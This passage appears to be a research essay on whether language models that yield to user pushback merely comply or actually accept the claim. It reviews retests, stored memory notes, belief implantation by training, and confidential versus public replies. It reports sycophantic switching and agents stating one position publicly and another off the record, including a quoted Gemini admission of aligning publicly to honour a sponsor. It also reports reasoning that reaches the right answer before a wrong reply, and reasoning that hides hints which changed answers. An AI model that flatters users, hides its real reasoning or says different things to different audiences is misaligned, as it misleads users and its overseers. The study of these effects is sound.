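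Rajasekaran and Vasileiou link the favoured words to informational influence, since the group may settle a choice between answers the model was already likely to give. They consider the words it never gave closer to normative influence. They use these terms only as labels for the two settings, and the second fits loosely because a word missing from 100 trials can still have a probability of up to about 3 per cent, and a near-synonym is usually a good answer. The far words are the best match for Asch's plainly wrong lines, but they had no effect, whereas Asch's students followed the majority in more than a third of such rounds.

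The experiment measures yielding well, but it has no follow-up question after the group phase, so it can't show whether any of the yielding was acceptance. Asking again in a fresh conversation would not have helped, because it would only have repeated the alone phase.

### Why a fresh retest finds no acceptance

Suppose a model is asked the same question in a fresh context before and after a conversation. Unless stored notes or new training carry something over, the context is empty and the weights are the same both times. Both answers are then random draws from the same distribution, p(y | x, ∅; θ), and any difference between them is sampling noise.

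Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia says "Canberra" in 90 of 100 trials when no one objects. When a user replies "No, that's wrong, it's Sydney" without giving a reason, the model says "Canberra" in only 30 of 100 trials. The researcher then repeats the original question in 100 fresh conversations and gets "Canberra" about 90 times again. (Two such samples of 100 differ by more than 8 points only about one time in twenty.) By the rule psychologists apply to people, the model was only complying. This seems right, because the user gave it no reason to change its answer.

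Now suppose the same model gets 17 × 24 right in only 10 of 100 trials and usually answers 418. This time the user points out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. The model then gives 408 in 95 of 100 trials. In fresh conversations it gives 408 about 10 times in 100, as before.

| User's message | Right answers alone | Right answers after the message | Right answers in a fresh retest |
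|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pushback against a right answer | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Sound correction of a wrong answer | 10 | 95 | 10 |

Here the user gave a valid argument and the model switched to the answer it supports, as we would want from someone who had understood it. The same rule would still count this as mere compliance. A student who followed the calculation would probably still say 408 the next day. The retest gives the same result whether the user offers a good reason or only contradicts the model, and it would do so for any other message.

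We can put this as a number, by dividing the change that is left at the retest by the change right after the message:

persistence = (retest − alone) / (after − alone)

For the bare pushback this is (90 − 90) / (30 − 90) = 0, and for the correction it is (10 − 10) / (95 − 10) = 0. In people the number could be zero or much higher, so a delayed retest is worth running on them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. One month after talking to GPT-4o, they still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect.

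Suppose a student who came to believe in Sydney would say "Canberra" a week later with probability 0.2, and a student who was only going along would say it with probability 0.95. Hearing "Canberra" then multiplies the odds of compliance over acceptance by nearly five. For the model, both probabilities are 0.9, whatever happened in the earlier conversation, so the retest doesn't change the odds.

Shnaidman (2026) shows the same thing in practice in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, an experiment on recovery from pressure. Shnaidman tested seven small open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving 14 combinations. A user argued for a wrong answer three times with growing insistence, and then Shnaidman tried various ways of restoring the model's original behaviour. Deleting the history and asking afresh worked in all 14 combinations. This result was almost guaranteed, because the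 prompt after deletion is word for word the prompt that gave the baseline. Shnaidman rightly treats this condition as a reference point.

Some researchers would also deny that a change must outlast the conversation to count. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) has one model try to persuade another over ten rounds and treats the resulting shift in answers as a change of belief. Whether or not "belief" is the right word, a fresh query can't detect such a change because it omits the text that produced it.

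### Retests that keep part of the conversation

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) calls a fresh context a "composite reset" because it removes several things at once: the pressure, the model's commitment to its earlier answers, the recency of those answers and the constraints of the ongoing discussion. In its experiments, a model first adopts a false answer, and then separate copies of the conversation continue in different ways. One copy might get up to ten neutral exchanges before the question is repeated, while another loses the pressure but keeps the rest. Unlike a fresh query, these retests can give different results for different messages, but each one violates an assumption of the human test.

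| Retest | What stays in view | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | only the question | accepted influence leaves a trace that survives its source |
| Same conversation after filler turns | the pushback, all the model's answers and the filler | the pressure is gone |
| Pushback deleted | the model's answers, including the one it gave under pressure | nothing in the new situation favours the earlier answer |
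| Model's own answers deleted | the pushback | the pressure is gone, and the same subject visibly answers twice |
| Conversation summarised | whatever the summary mentions | the trace is one that the influence left in the subject |

Filler turns look most like the week before a student's retest, except that the user's message is still in the context after ten filler turns, while the student's friend is gone after a week. Even explicit attempts to cancel the message did little in Shnaidman's experiment. Asking the model to ignore the earlier pressure restored its original behaviour in 2 of the 14 combinations, and having the user admit to being wrong also restored it in 2. For example, on one set of questions, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9 per cent before any pressure, 92 per cent under pressure, and 75 per cent after the request to ignore it.

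This result may reflect acceptance, because a model that was only agreeing with the user should have switched back once the user took the claim back. It could also reflect the model's own wrong answers, which were still in the transcript. Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to stand by an answer they can see. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the effect of those answers.

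Filler can also change answers by itself. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that six small open-weight models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 10.3 per cent of the time when asked to double-check, and 19.7 per cent of the time after six neutral reminder lines, although neither prompt mentioned another answer. In Shnaidman's experiment, a neutral history of the same length left the probability of the user's wrong answer almost unchanged. These results are compatible, because neutral text can make a model change its answer without favouring any particular replacement. A retest after filler therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same filler without the pushback.

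To remove the pushback, a researcher has to delete the claim itself as well as its attribution to a speaker. Hu and Qu inserted the line "The answer is X" six times with no speaker, where X was a wrong option, and this overturned 66.5 per cent of right answers. Deleting only some of the messages also leaves much of the effect. In five of Shnaidman's combinations where the pressure had a large lasting effect, the wrong answer's probability stayed 46 points above the baseline with the full history and 28 points above it when only the mildest message remained. It returned to the baseline once all three messages were deleted.

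Hiding a model's earlier answers, or hiding that they were its own, has had very different effects. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), hiding Qwen3.5-4B's first answer raised its rate of yielding to a unanimous group from 8 to 89 per cent. Huang and colleagues went back to their saved discussions and asked the agents for their own view, once with the agents' earlier messages labelled as theirs and once with those messages anonymised. The agents kept 86.4 per cent of their false answers both times. One likely reason for the difference is that Ni and Zou hid a correct answer that had kept the model from yielding, while an agent in a ten-way discussion could still see several other speakers giving the false answer.

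The two manipulations also differ in that the model can still read anonymised text but not removed text. Removing a model's replies doesn't necessarily make the conversation worse, though. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that later replies were often just as good when one-sentence summaries replaced everything the model had said before. They also found that errors can spread from a model's past replies to its later ones, so deleting those replies can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the user.

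The effect of a summary of the whole conversation depends heavily on who writes it. A neutral summary restored the original behaviour in 11 of Shnaidman's 14 combinations, but it also stated that no user claim should count as verified evidence, which itself pushes the model back towards the original answer. Even a remark that some people mention the wrong answer raised that answer's probability by 16 points after a reset request, and a statement that the answer was unsupported or incorrect still raised it by 7. The user's direct pressure raised it by 30.

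Researchers can use these retests to find out which part of a conversation keeps a wrong answer in place. This is useful, for example, when building a chatbot that should recover from a user's mistake. Whether the model has accepted the answer is a separate question.

### The bare question is also a context

A defender of fresh queries could grant all this and reply that they still show how the model answers when nobody is influencing it. On this view, p(y | x, ∅; θ) is the model's own answer, and any different answer under pressure is a departure from it. This view has some merit, because the next user will get the fresh answer, and a large gap between it and the answer under pressure is a good reason to worry about the pressure.

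But the baseline context ∅ is never really empty. Shnaidman's baseline prompt tells the model it is a careful, independent assistant and asks it to use only factual knowledge. A different opening might well have produced a different baseline. Hu and Qu cite a 2025 paper by Brucks and Toubia for the conclusion that there is "no neutral prompt".

In the frontier-model experiment, the models' answers for the sentence about the boy at his new school depended on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 filled the blank with "isolation" more often than any other word and never wrote "alienation" in 100 trials. When the same sentence came with options that included both words, and no other participants, it chose "isolation" only 7 per cent of the time and nearly always chose "alienation". Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 4 Argon also preferred "alienation" to their own most frequent word, though none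 of them had written it unprompted. Both formats use fresh conversations without pressure, but they point to different words as the model's own answer.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. They assigned each model five personas, meaning characters to speak as. They also reworded the personas, instructions and questions, and changed the symbols that marked the options, all without changing the meaning. For a substantial share of the questions, these changes explained more of the variation in the answers than the personas did.

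One reason is that a model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) credits Gui and Toubia with the point that changing a prompt can alter what a model infers about things the researcher never mentioned. For example, a question with options from A to D looks like an exam, while the same question in a casual message looks like small talk. A prompt can also leave the persona open. YS specified it, and the agents' private answers followed it. If a researcher doesn't specify a persona, the model normally answers in the role its training made the default, that of a helpful assistant.

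How much the wording matters depends on the question. A well-trained model will name Canberra as Australia's capital under almost any wording, but its opinions and its choices between near-synonyms are less stable. A researcher can measure the effect of wording by asking the question in several equivalent ways, both with and without the pushback. If the share of "Canberra" answers ranges from 85 to 95 per cent across wordings, a fall to 30 per cent is clearly due to the pushback, but a fall from 90 to 86 per cent could come from the wording alone.

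## Changes that outlast the conversation

A delayed retest can detect acceptance only if the conversation changed something that lasts until the retest. If the retest takes place in a new conversation, only a stored note or a change in the weights can carry over. What the retest measures then depends on what the note or the training data contains.

### Notes that come back as context

ChatGPT has kept notes about its users since April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that it at first wrote them during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes notes without being asked. The 2026 version also updates old notes, so a note about a trip to Singapore planned for July is changed after July to say that the trip has happened. When a user sends a new message, the system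 adds stored information that looks relevant. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the sources displayed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it, so a researcher using the ordinary product can't be sure which notes were in the model's context.

Claude saves notes by topic during the chat. By default it leaves out politics, religion, health and similar subjects, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An argument about an election may therefore leave no note, while one about a deadline would.

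Agents, programs that let a model do longer tasks with tools, work in much the same way. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, begins every session with a fresh context. It then loads up to 200 lines of notes it wrote earlier, partly from the user's corrections, as Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes. Developers who build their own agents can use a tool that lets the model request to read or write files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* specifies that the developer's program carries out these requests and keeps the files.

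If m is the note, the retest draws its answer from

y ~ p(y | x, m; θ),

with the same weights θ as before. The result depends on whether the software wrote a note about the exchange, whether it retrieved that note for this question, and how the model answers with the note in view. Suppose a user has insisted that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The software might save "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which looks something like a belief the model has taken over. It might equally save "The user thinks the capital is Sydney". That note records only a disagreement, and it brings the pressure back, because the model again knows what this user wants to hear. If the model then says "Sydney", the retest has failed to remove the source of pressure, and the researcher would have to read the note to find out.

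Notes can also move from one model to another. Anthropic lets users export their notes and import notes from other companies' assistants, though it calls the feature experimental. A model that never took part in the argument about Sydney could therefore give the answer the argument produced. This differs from the student who goes home believing in Sydney, because the note belongs to the user's account rather than to the model.

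### How notes change answers

*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, calls this problem memory-induced sycophancy. Sycophancy means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, and *PersistBench* defines the memory-induced kind as a reply that defers to a user's stored beliefs or traits when the question calls for a neutral, factual answer. A related benchmark, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), tests whether an agent can tell when to use a retrieved note and when to ignore it.

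*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful numbers. It used 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas with a strong consensus about the right action. For each one, two instances of a language model wrote a short conversation in which a user expressed a misconception that pointed to a wrong answer. The tested model then answered the question with no other context, with the whole conversation, or with only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from the conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the answer the misconception favoured, as a percentage of the questions it got right with no other context.

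| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, asked again | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Whole conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes by Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| Notes by MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes by Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |

On the moral dilemmas, the notes had a much larger effect than the conversation they came from. With Mem0's figures, the earlier formula for persistence gives (41.2 − 1.0) / (5.7 − 1.0), or about 8.6. A value of 1 would mean that the whole effect had lasted, so 8.6 cannot be the share of the influence that survived and instead reflects a new, stronger influence that the software created from the original one.

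This seems to happen because of what the notes leave out. Bensal and colleagues found that the systems tended to save snippets of what the user said and drop the context that corrected it. With Mem0, the switching rate on moral dilemmas was 43.7 per cent when the assistant in the conversation had supported the user's misconception and 42.1 per cent when it had argued against it. So even if an assistant disagrees with a user, its answer in a later conversation can still shift to the user's view. With Zep, the rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent when the assistant had argued against the misconception, apparently because the notes kept more of what the assistant said. The rate fell most when the user admitted the mistake, reaching 6.9 per cent with Mem0.

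The rate also depends on how the software introduces the notes. Across the systems, it was 31.2 per cent on the moral dilemmas when notes came under the usual memory instructions, and 20.0 per cent when the same notes were presented as earlier chat. Some of the switching may come from models taking a note about the user's moral views as a hint about whose standards to apply. Notes can also carry true claims. When the user had been right and the model wrong, Mem0's notes moved the model to the right moral answer 86.7 per cent of the time.

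In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's whole chat history, or with a profile that a model had written from that history. The changes below are regression estimates in percentage points.

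| Model | Sycophantic replies without context (%) | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

The conflicts came from strangers' posts and the students had not argued with the chatbot about them, so the models that became more agreeable were not accepting a claim the students had made. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may have increased agreement more than the profile's contents did. A researcher who finds more agreement in a retest with notes therefore needs a comparison in which the model gets notes about the same user but none about the disputed question. Otherwise a general tendency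 to agree with a known user would look like a lasting change of view.

### Training as a lasting trace

Training that changes the weights from θ to θ′ is closer to what happens when a student is persuaded. The new weights affect every later conversation, and nobody can undo the change by deleting a message or note from the context. The retest now compares p(y | x, ∅; θ′) with p(y | x, ∅; θ), and the two can differ.

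But training can also teach a model to repeat a sentence without connecting it to anything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore tested how deep an implanted belief goes. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, ranging from plausible events to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this training with putting the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions, and with editing the claim directly into the model's weights.

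The tests looked at three properties:

1. Use in reasoning. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.

2. Survival under challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

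3. Internal representation. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. The researchers trained truth probes, which separate true from false statements, and checked which side the implanted claim fell on.

On the first test, models used a claim from the prompt in their code and estimates much as they used one from training. When challenged, the prompted models often gave the claim up, while the document-trained models mostly defended it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Direct editing did poorly throughout. In a test with Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning did not dislodge the trained beliefs either.

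Absurd claims were the main exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The standard probes classified most claims as true, whether they came from training or from a prompt, so the probes alone would not have revealed the weakness of the prompted claims. A stricter probe, trained to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, detected all but the most plausible trained claims. Slocum and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily mean the model disbelieved the claims it had been trained on. The probe may have been reacting to a quirk of the synthetic documents, which contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

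How firmly a model treats something in its context as knowledge, however, depends partly on its earlier training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models on documents about many invented facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put a new false fact in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without naming the prompt as its source rose from 9 per cent in the original Qwen3-8B to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts. Under pushback, though, the trained model gave up these new facts more readily than models trained on the particular fact did.

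Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for never mentioning the prompt. They point out that this could teach it to stop mentioning its source without changing how strongly it believes the fact. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between complying and accepting.

### Beliefs learned from first-person reactions

In the studies above, the belief appears somewhere in the training text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, mostly left it out. Their October experiment drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a person's core beliefs about herself shape what she notices, how she explains events and whether she tries. They trained ten open-weight models on about 340 short replies to everyday events such as a late bus. All the replies in a set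 reflected the same core belief, one of six, such as being incapable or being capable, but hardly any named it.

After training, each model answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. A random choice would match the trained belief 16.7 per cent of the time. Models chose the matching reply 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before on kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why something had happened or what the speaker would do next. On ordinary factual questions that both groups could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions also answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on "capable" ones. Without that option, the two groups did about equally well, so the training had changed how the models used their knowledge without removing it.

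The effect persisted when the models' role changed. In training, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, but the shift kept 44 to 88 per cent of its size when the prompt described a helpful assistant or was missing. This resembles Kelman's internalisation more than his identification, because an opinion tied to one role should disappear outside it.

Wu and colleagues then gave untrained models the same beliefs in the prompt. The best of five prompts moved the questionnaire choices by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model, and prompts reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions were competence tasks in Qwen3-8B, where only training worked. The researchers conclude that the behaviour follows from the belief and not from the training itself. The comparison slightly favours the prompts, because the persona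 description named some of the patterns the questionnaire measures. Still, a belief that affects a wide range of a model's answers need not last, because a few lines in the prompt can have much the same effect until someone removes them.

The word "belief" may overstate this result. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the shift was therefore a general leaning towards certain replies, whatever the situation. The researchers also didn't test long conversations or contrary evidence, so it isn't known whether these beliefs would survive the kind of challenge Slocum and colleagues used.

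### Education or an Asch session

These experiments show that a model can acquire something that lasts, spreads to related questions and, for plausible facts, withstands argument. It is much less clear that the results apply to pushback. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant one claim, whereas a user who insists on Sydney writes a sentence or two. The developers choose the training text, and there is no user for the model to agree with. The model also never gives one answer and then switches under pressure, so there is no public answer to compare with a private one. This kind of training is more like learning from sources that all agree than like facing the group pressure in Asch's experiments. It also changes the answers every user gets, whereas the student's friend changes only one student's answer.

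Some systems do narrow the gap by training on what users say. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) notes that models are often good at revising their behaviour once they see a user's follow-up message. Its method compares the original reply with what the model would have done had it seen that message, and uses the difference to change the weights. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which a deployed model collects experience, a server trains it on lessons from that experience, and the new version goes back to users. Ordinary chats can also influence later models, though more slowly. OpenAI may use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off, but one user's insistence would be a tiny part of a very large collection.

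For a system that learns in this way, a delayed retest could be fair. The researcher would start with two identical copies of the model and train one on conversations in which a user insists on Sydney. The other would get the same training on matching conversations without the pushback. Both would then answer in fresh conversations with stored notes switched off, and the lasting effect would be

p(Sydney | x, ∅; θ_push) − p(Sydney | x, ∅; θ_control).

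The second copy is needed because training can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the claim. In the first-person study, even emotionally neutral replies made three models choose the "worthy" response 14 to 24 points more often.

The question should also come from a different user, since the model may have learned to say "Sydney" only to the person who insisted on it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a central problem for such systems, because a single message can call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. Questions that depend on the answer, such as where a new ambassador to Australia should look for a house, would show whether the change goes beyond one sentence. As with people, it would help to ask both soon after the update and later, since further training may erase the change.

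Even then, the model may have first answered "Sydney" only to yield to the user. If a system trains towards whatever the model would say after the user's message, it can store a polite concession in the weights as easily as a sound correction. The researcher could check by training another copy on the conversation in which the user works out 17 × 24 step by step. If the bare insistence on Sydney lasts as well as the worked calculation, the system is retaining what users say regardless of their reasons.

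## Off-the-record replies and hidden reasoning

Psychologists can also ask the student in private straight away, while she still remembers what her friend said. Researchers can do something similar with a language model in two ways. They can ask for an off-the-record reply, telling the model that nobody else in the conversation will see it. Or they can let the model write hidden reasoning before it answers, and read that reasoning themselves. Hidden reasoning can change the public reply because it is in the context when the model writes that reply, whereas an off-the-record reply normally has no effect on the public one.

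### Public and confidential replies to the same conversation

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, ran 750 debates, each between two agents using the same model. Over five rounds, the agents discussed whether to submit a scientific manuscript, promote a job candidate or endorse a climate bill. Their roles gave them reasons to disagree. In the promotion debate, for example, one agent was a mid-level manager who wanted documented evidence, and the other was the senior leader sponsoring the candidate.

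At each turn, the researchers asked the agent for its position in separate calls. One call said that the other participant would not see the reply, and another asked for a public statement. If h is the agent's role description together with the public discussion so far, the two replies are

y_private ~ p(y | h, "confidential"; θ)

y_public ~ p(y | h, "public"; θ)

Only the public statement entered the shared transcript, so an agent never saw its own confidential replies from earlier rounds. If it held the same private position for five rounds, it had computed that position afresh each time.

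Some debates gave the first agent a reason to agree in public. The manager's instructions might mention that the senior leader had once secured the manager's promotion, or would soon help decide the next one. Other debates added background that supported the agent's assigned outlook, and the baseline debates added nothing. The 750 debates covered ten models, three decisions and five conditions, with five repeats of each combination.

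The first agent's public and private positions differed on 2.8 per cent of turns in the baseline, 0.5 per cent when the extra background supported its outlook, and 39.9 per cent when it had a reason to align. Its partner, which the pressure did not target, stayed at 0.6 per cent. The table shows the first agent's figures under pressure to align, each based on 75 turns from 15 debates.

| Model | Gap when the pressure came from a past event (%) | Gap when it came from an expected future event (%) |
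|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| Grok 4 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| GLM-5 | 82.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.3 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

The public and off-the-record replies differed in their arguments as well as their positions. After the researchers removed the stated positions, a classifier put the average probability of a contradiction between the two replies at 19.4 per cent under pressure to align, up from 2.1 per cent in the baseline. In some off-the-record replies, the models mentioned the pressure. In one promotion debate, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", and added that the evidence for promotion was still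 insufficient.

That reads like the student admitting she only said "Sydney" to keep her friend happy. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential replies as a second output, useful because it can be compared with the first, and explicitly decline to treat them as access to what a model believes.

### Confidentiality as part of the prompt

Their caution is justified. A person in a voting booth really is out of sight, and knows it. For a model, the privacy consists of a sentence in the context, and the same weights then compute both replies. The model may simply write what a person in that role would say in confidence, and its training text must contain many people who say one thing in a meeting and another afterwards. (Whether a model has any view apart from the roles it plays is a further question.)

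The role descriptions also supplied some of the private opinions. The manager's description said that, on the documented evidence alone, the manager would be inclined to delay the promotion. In one version of the climate debate, the first agent read that its organisation had once had private reservations about the chair's strategy, had supported it publicly, and had then received a large grant. If that agent endorses the bill in public and opposes it in confidence, it is following a pattern its instructions already described. The role descriptions can't fully explain the gaps between public and private answers, though, because the largest gaps came from the manuscript debate, where the first agent's description was fairly balanced between publishing quickly and checking the results.

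Agents don't always resist the pressure in confidential replies either. In one promotion debate, Grok 4 stressed formal criteria in public but supported the candidate off the record, out of gratitude to the senior leader. When the pressure came from an expected future event, DeepSeek V3.2 sided with its partner on 10.7 per cent of turns in public and 26.7 per cent in confidence. This is the opposite of what we would expect if confidential replies revealed an opinion unaffected by the pressure. The agent's dependence on its partner stays in the context for both calls, which matches the middle column of Kelman's table, where the source can't see the answer but the person is still thinking about the source.

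A gap between the channels shows that the model's answer depends on who it is told will read it. Other explanations are unlikely because the baseline debates had the same random sampling and promise of confidentiality but hardly any gap. This matters for an agent that will speak on somebody's behalf, whatever we think about its beliefs.

We can infer much less from the absence of a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 has one of the smallest gaps in the table, but its answers still shifted under pressure from an expected future event. It sided with its partner on 36.0 per cent of turns in public and 26.7 per cent in confidence, compared with 1.3 per cent in both channels in the baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no gap in that condition because it sided with its partner on 33.3 per cent of turns in each channel. Equal movement could mean that the model came to hold the partner's view, or that it complied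 in both channels because it gave the promise of confidentiality no weight.

### Named and secret ballots

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* reports a simpler experiment. The prompt placed a model in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It gave the model a "current private preference" for one fruit and reported that several other participants preferred the alternative. One sentence then described the vote as either a named ballot that everyone could see or a secret ballot. The question has no correct answer, so a difference between the model's public and secret votes should reflect normative influence, the wish to fit in.

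When four people disagreed with the model, four of the six models switched more often in the named ballot than in the secret one. In the named ballot, telling the model that its vote would count in its performance review increased switching in five models, compared with telling it that the vote would not count. The named ballot alone had little effect on GPT-5.1, but mentioning the review had a strong effect. Telling the model that it would keep working with the same people increased switching in four models. Llama 3.1 70B could not switch more often because it already switched every time in a named ballot.

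Informational influence also had an effect on all the models except Llama 3.1 8B, which switched more when the prompt said that the others had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. In roughly the first 25 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the named ballot and the information about the room shifted activations in different directions. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity work differently inside the model. That may be right, but two sentences with different meanings would probably produce different activations anyway.

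The researchers assigned these models their private preferences, as with the agents in YS's discussions. The experiment shows that the description of the audience affects how often a model abandons an assigned preference. It can't show whether a model keeps its own opinion after the vote, because the model never gave one.

### Right reasoning followed by a wrong reply

Hidden reasoning has an advantage over these methods, because the model writes it in the same run as the public reply. If r is the reasoning, the probability of a particular piece of reasoning followed by a particular reply is

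p(r, y | x, c; θ) = p(r | x, c; θ) · p(y | x, c, r; θ).

A researcher can therefore check whether the model had already written down the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, which can run with its hidden reasoning switched on or off. They asked it a question and then pushed back eight times, for example by expressing doubt, citing experts or suggesting a wrong answer. For questions the model first answered correctly but later got wrong, they identified the first wrong reply. In a separate call, Qwen3-32B itself read the reasoning before that reply, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and reported which option the reasoning had settled on.

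The reasoning had reached the right answer in 50.7 per cent of 67 such cases on a set of general-knowledge questions, and in 50.0 per cent of 40 on a harder set. In one case, the user had only asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found. The model worked through the options again, concluded that C was correct, and then answered D.

With reasoning switched off, the figures were 12.8 and 14.6 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning causes the gap. Part of the contrast probably comes from the set-up, because reasoning can more easily contradict an answer when the model writes the two separately. The figures for Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its reasoning and answer in the same text, were only 19.0 and 22.2 per cent, though these come from 30 cases in all.

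These cases come closer to public compliance than anything else in this section, because the model writes one answer in its reasoning and gives the user another. But the reasoning isn't always clear. When GPT-4o reread 100 of the cases where Qwen3-32B had reasoned correctly but answered wrongly, it found the same conclusion in 86 and no definite conclusion in 13.

The researchers also checked the probability of each answer letter at the point where the model was due to give one. The correct letter was the most likely one in 84 per cent of these cases, with an average probability of 0.82. The researchers infer that something overrides the correct answer while the model is writing its reply. Random sampling could also explain some of these replies, because the count includes only wrong ones.

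Li and colleagues also tried to repair the replies by making the model answer again in line with its reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions, this replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 56 per cent of the cases where they intervened, and corrected a wrong answer in only 13 per cent. By then the reasoning usually covered both the user's wrong option and the right one, and the model often gave the wrong one in its new answer.

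In the other half of the first wrong replies, the reasoning was also wrong or reached no clear conclusion. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a paper on models that interpret images, lists signs that the pressure has affected the reasoning. One is that the model reaches the right answer and then switches to the user's wrong one without citing anything new in the image. This is closer to acceptance because the private reasoning has changed along with the public reply, but a model can also concede in its reasoning without accepting the answer.

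Reasoning also changes the answers. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B switched from a right first answer to a wrong one 12.0 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 30.1 per cent with it off. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found a different effect in the smaller Qwen3-4B, which had its hidden reasoning switched off but could write before giving a final answer. After a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers when it could write at most 96 tokens, and 43.2 per cent when it could write 1,024. With the higher limit, it also gave up more of its right answers, 13.6 per cent compared with 8.4. A researcher who switches reasoning on to see what a model privately thinks may therefore get a different answer from the one the model would have given without it.

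### How far the reasoning explains the answer

Even when the reasoning and the reply agree, the reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the factors that produced the answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

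Yanda Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found overall acknowledgement rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for hints from an authority such as the professor, and 35.5 per cent for hints that showed the model an answer it had supposedly given earlier. So models often fail to mention the influence of a previous answer, which Kumaran and colleagues found to be strong.

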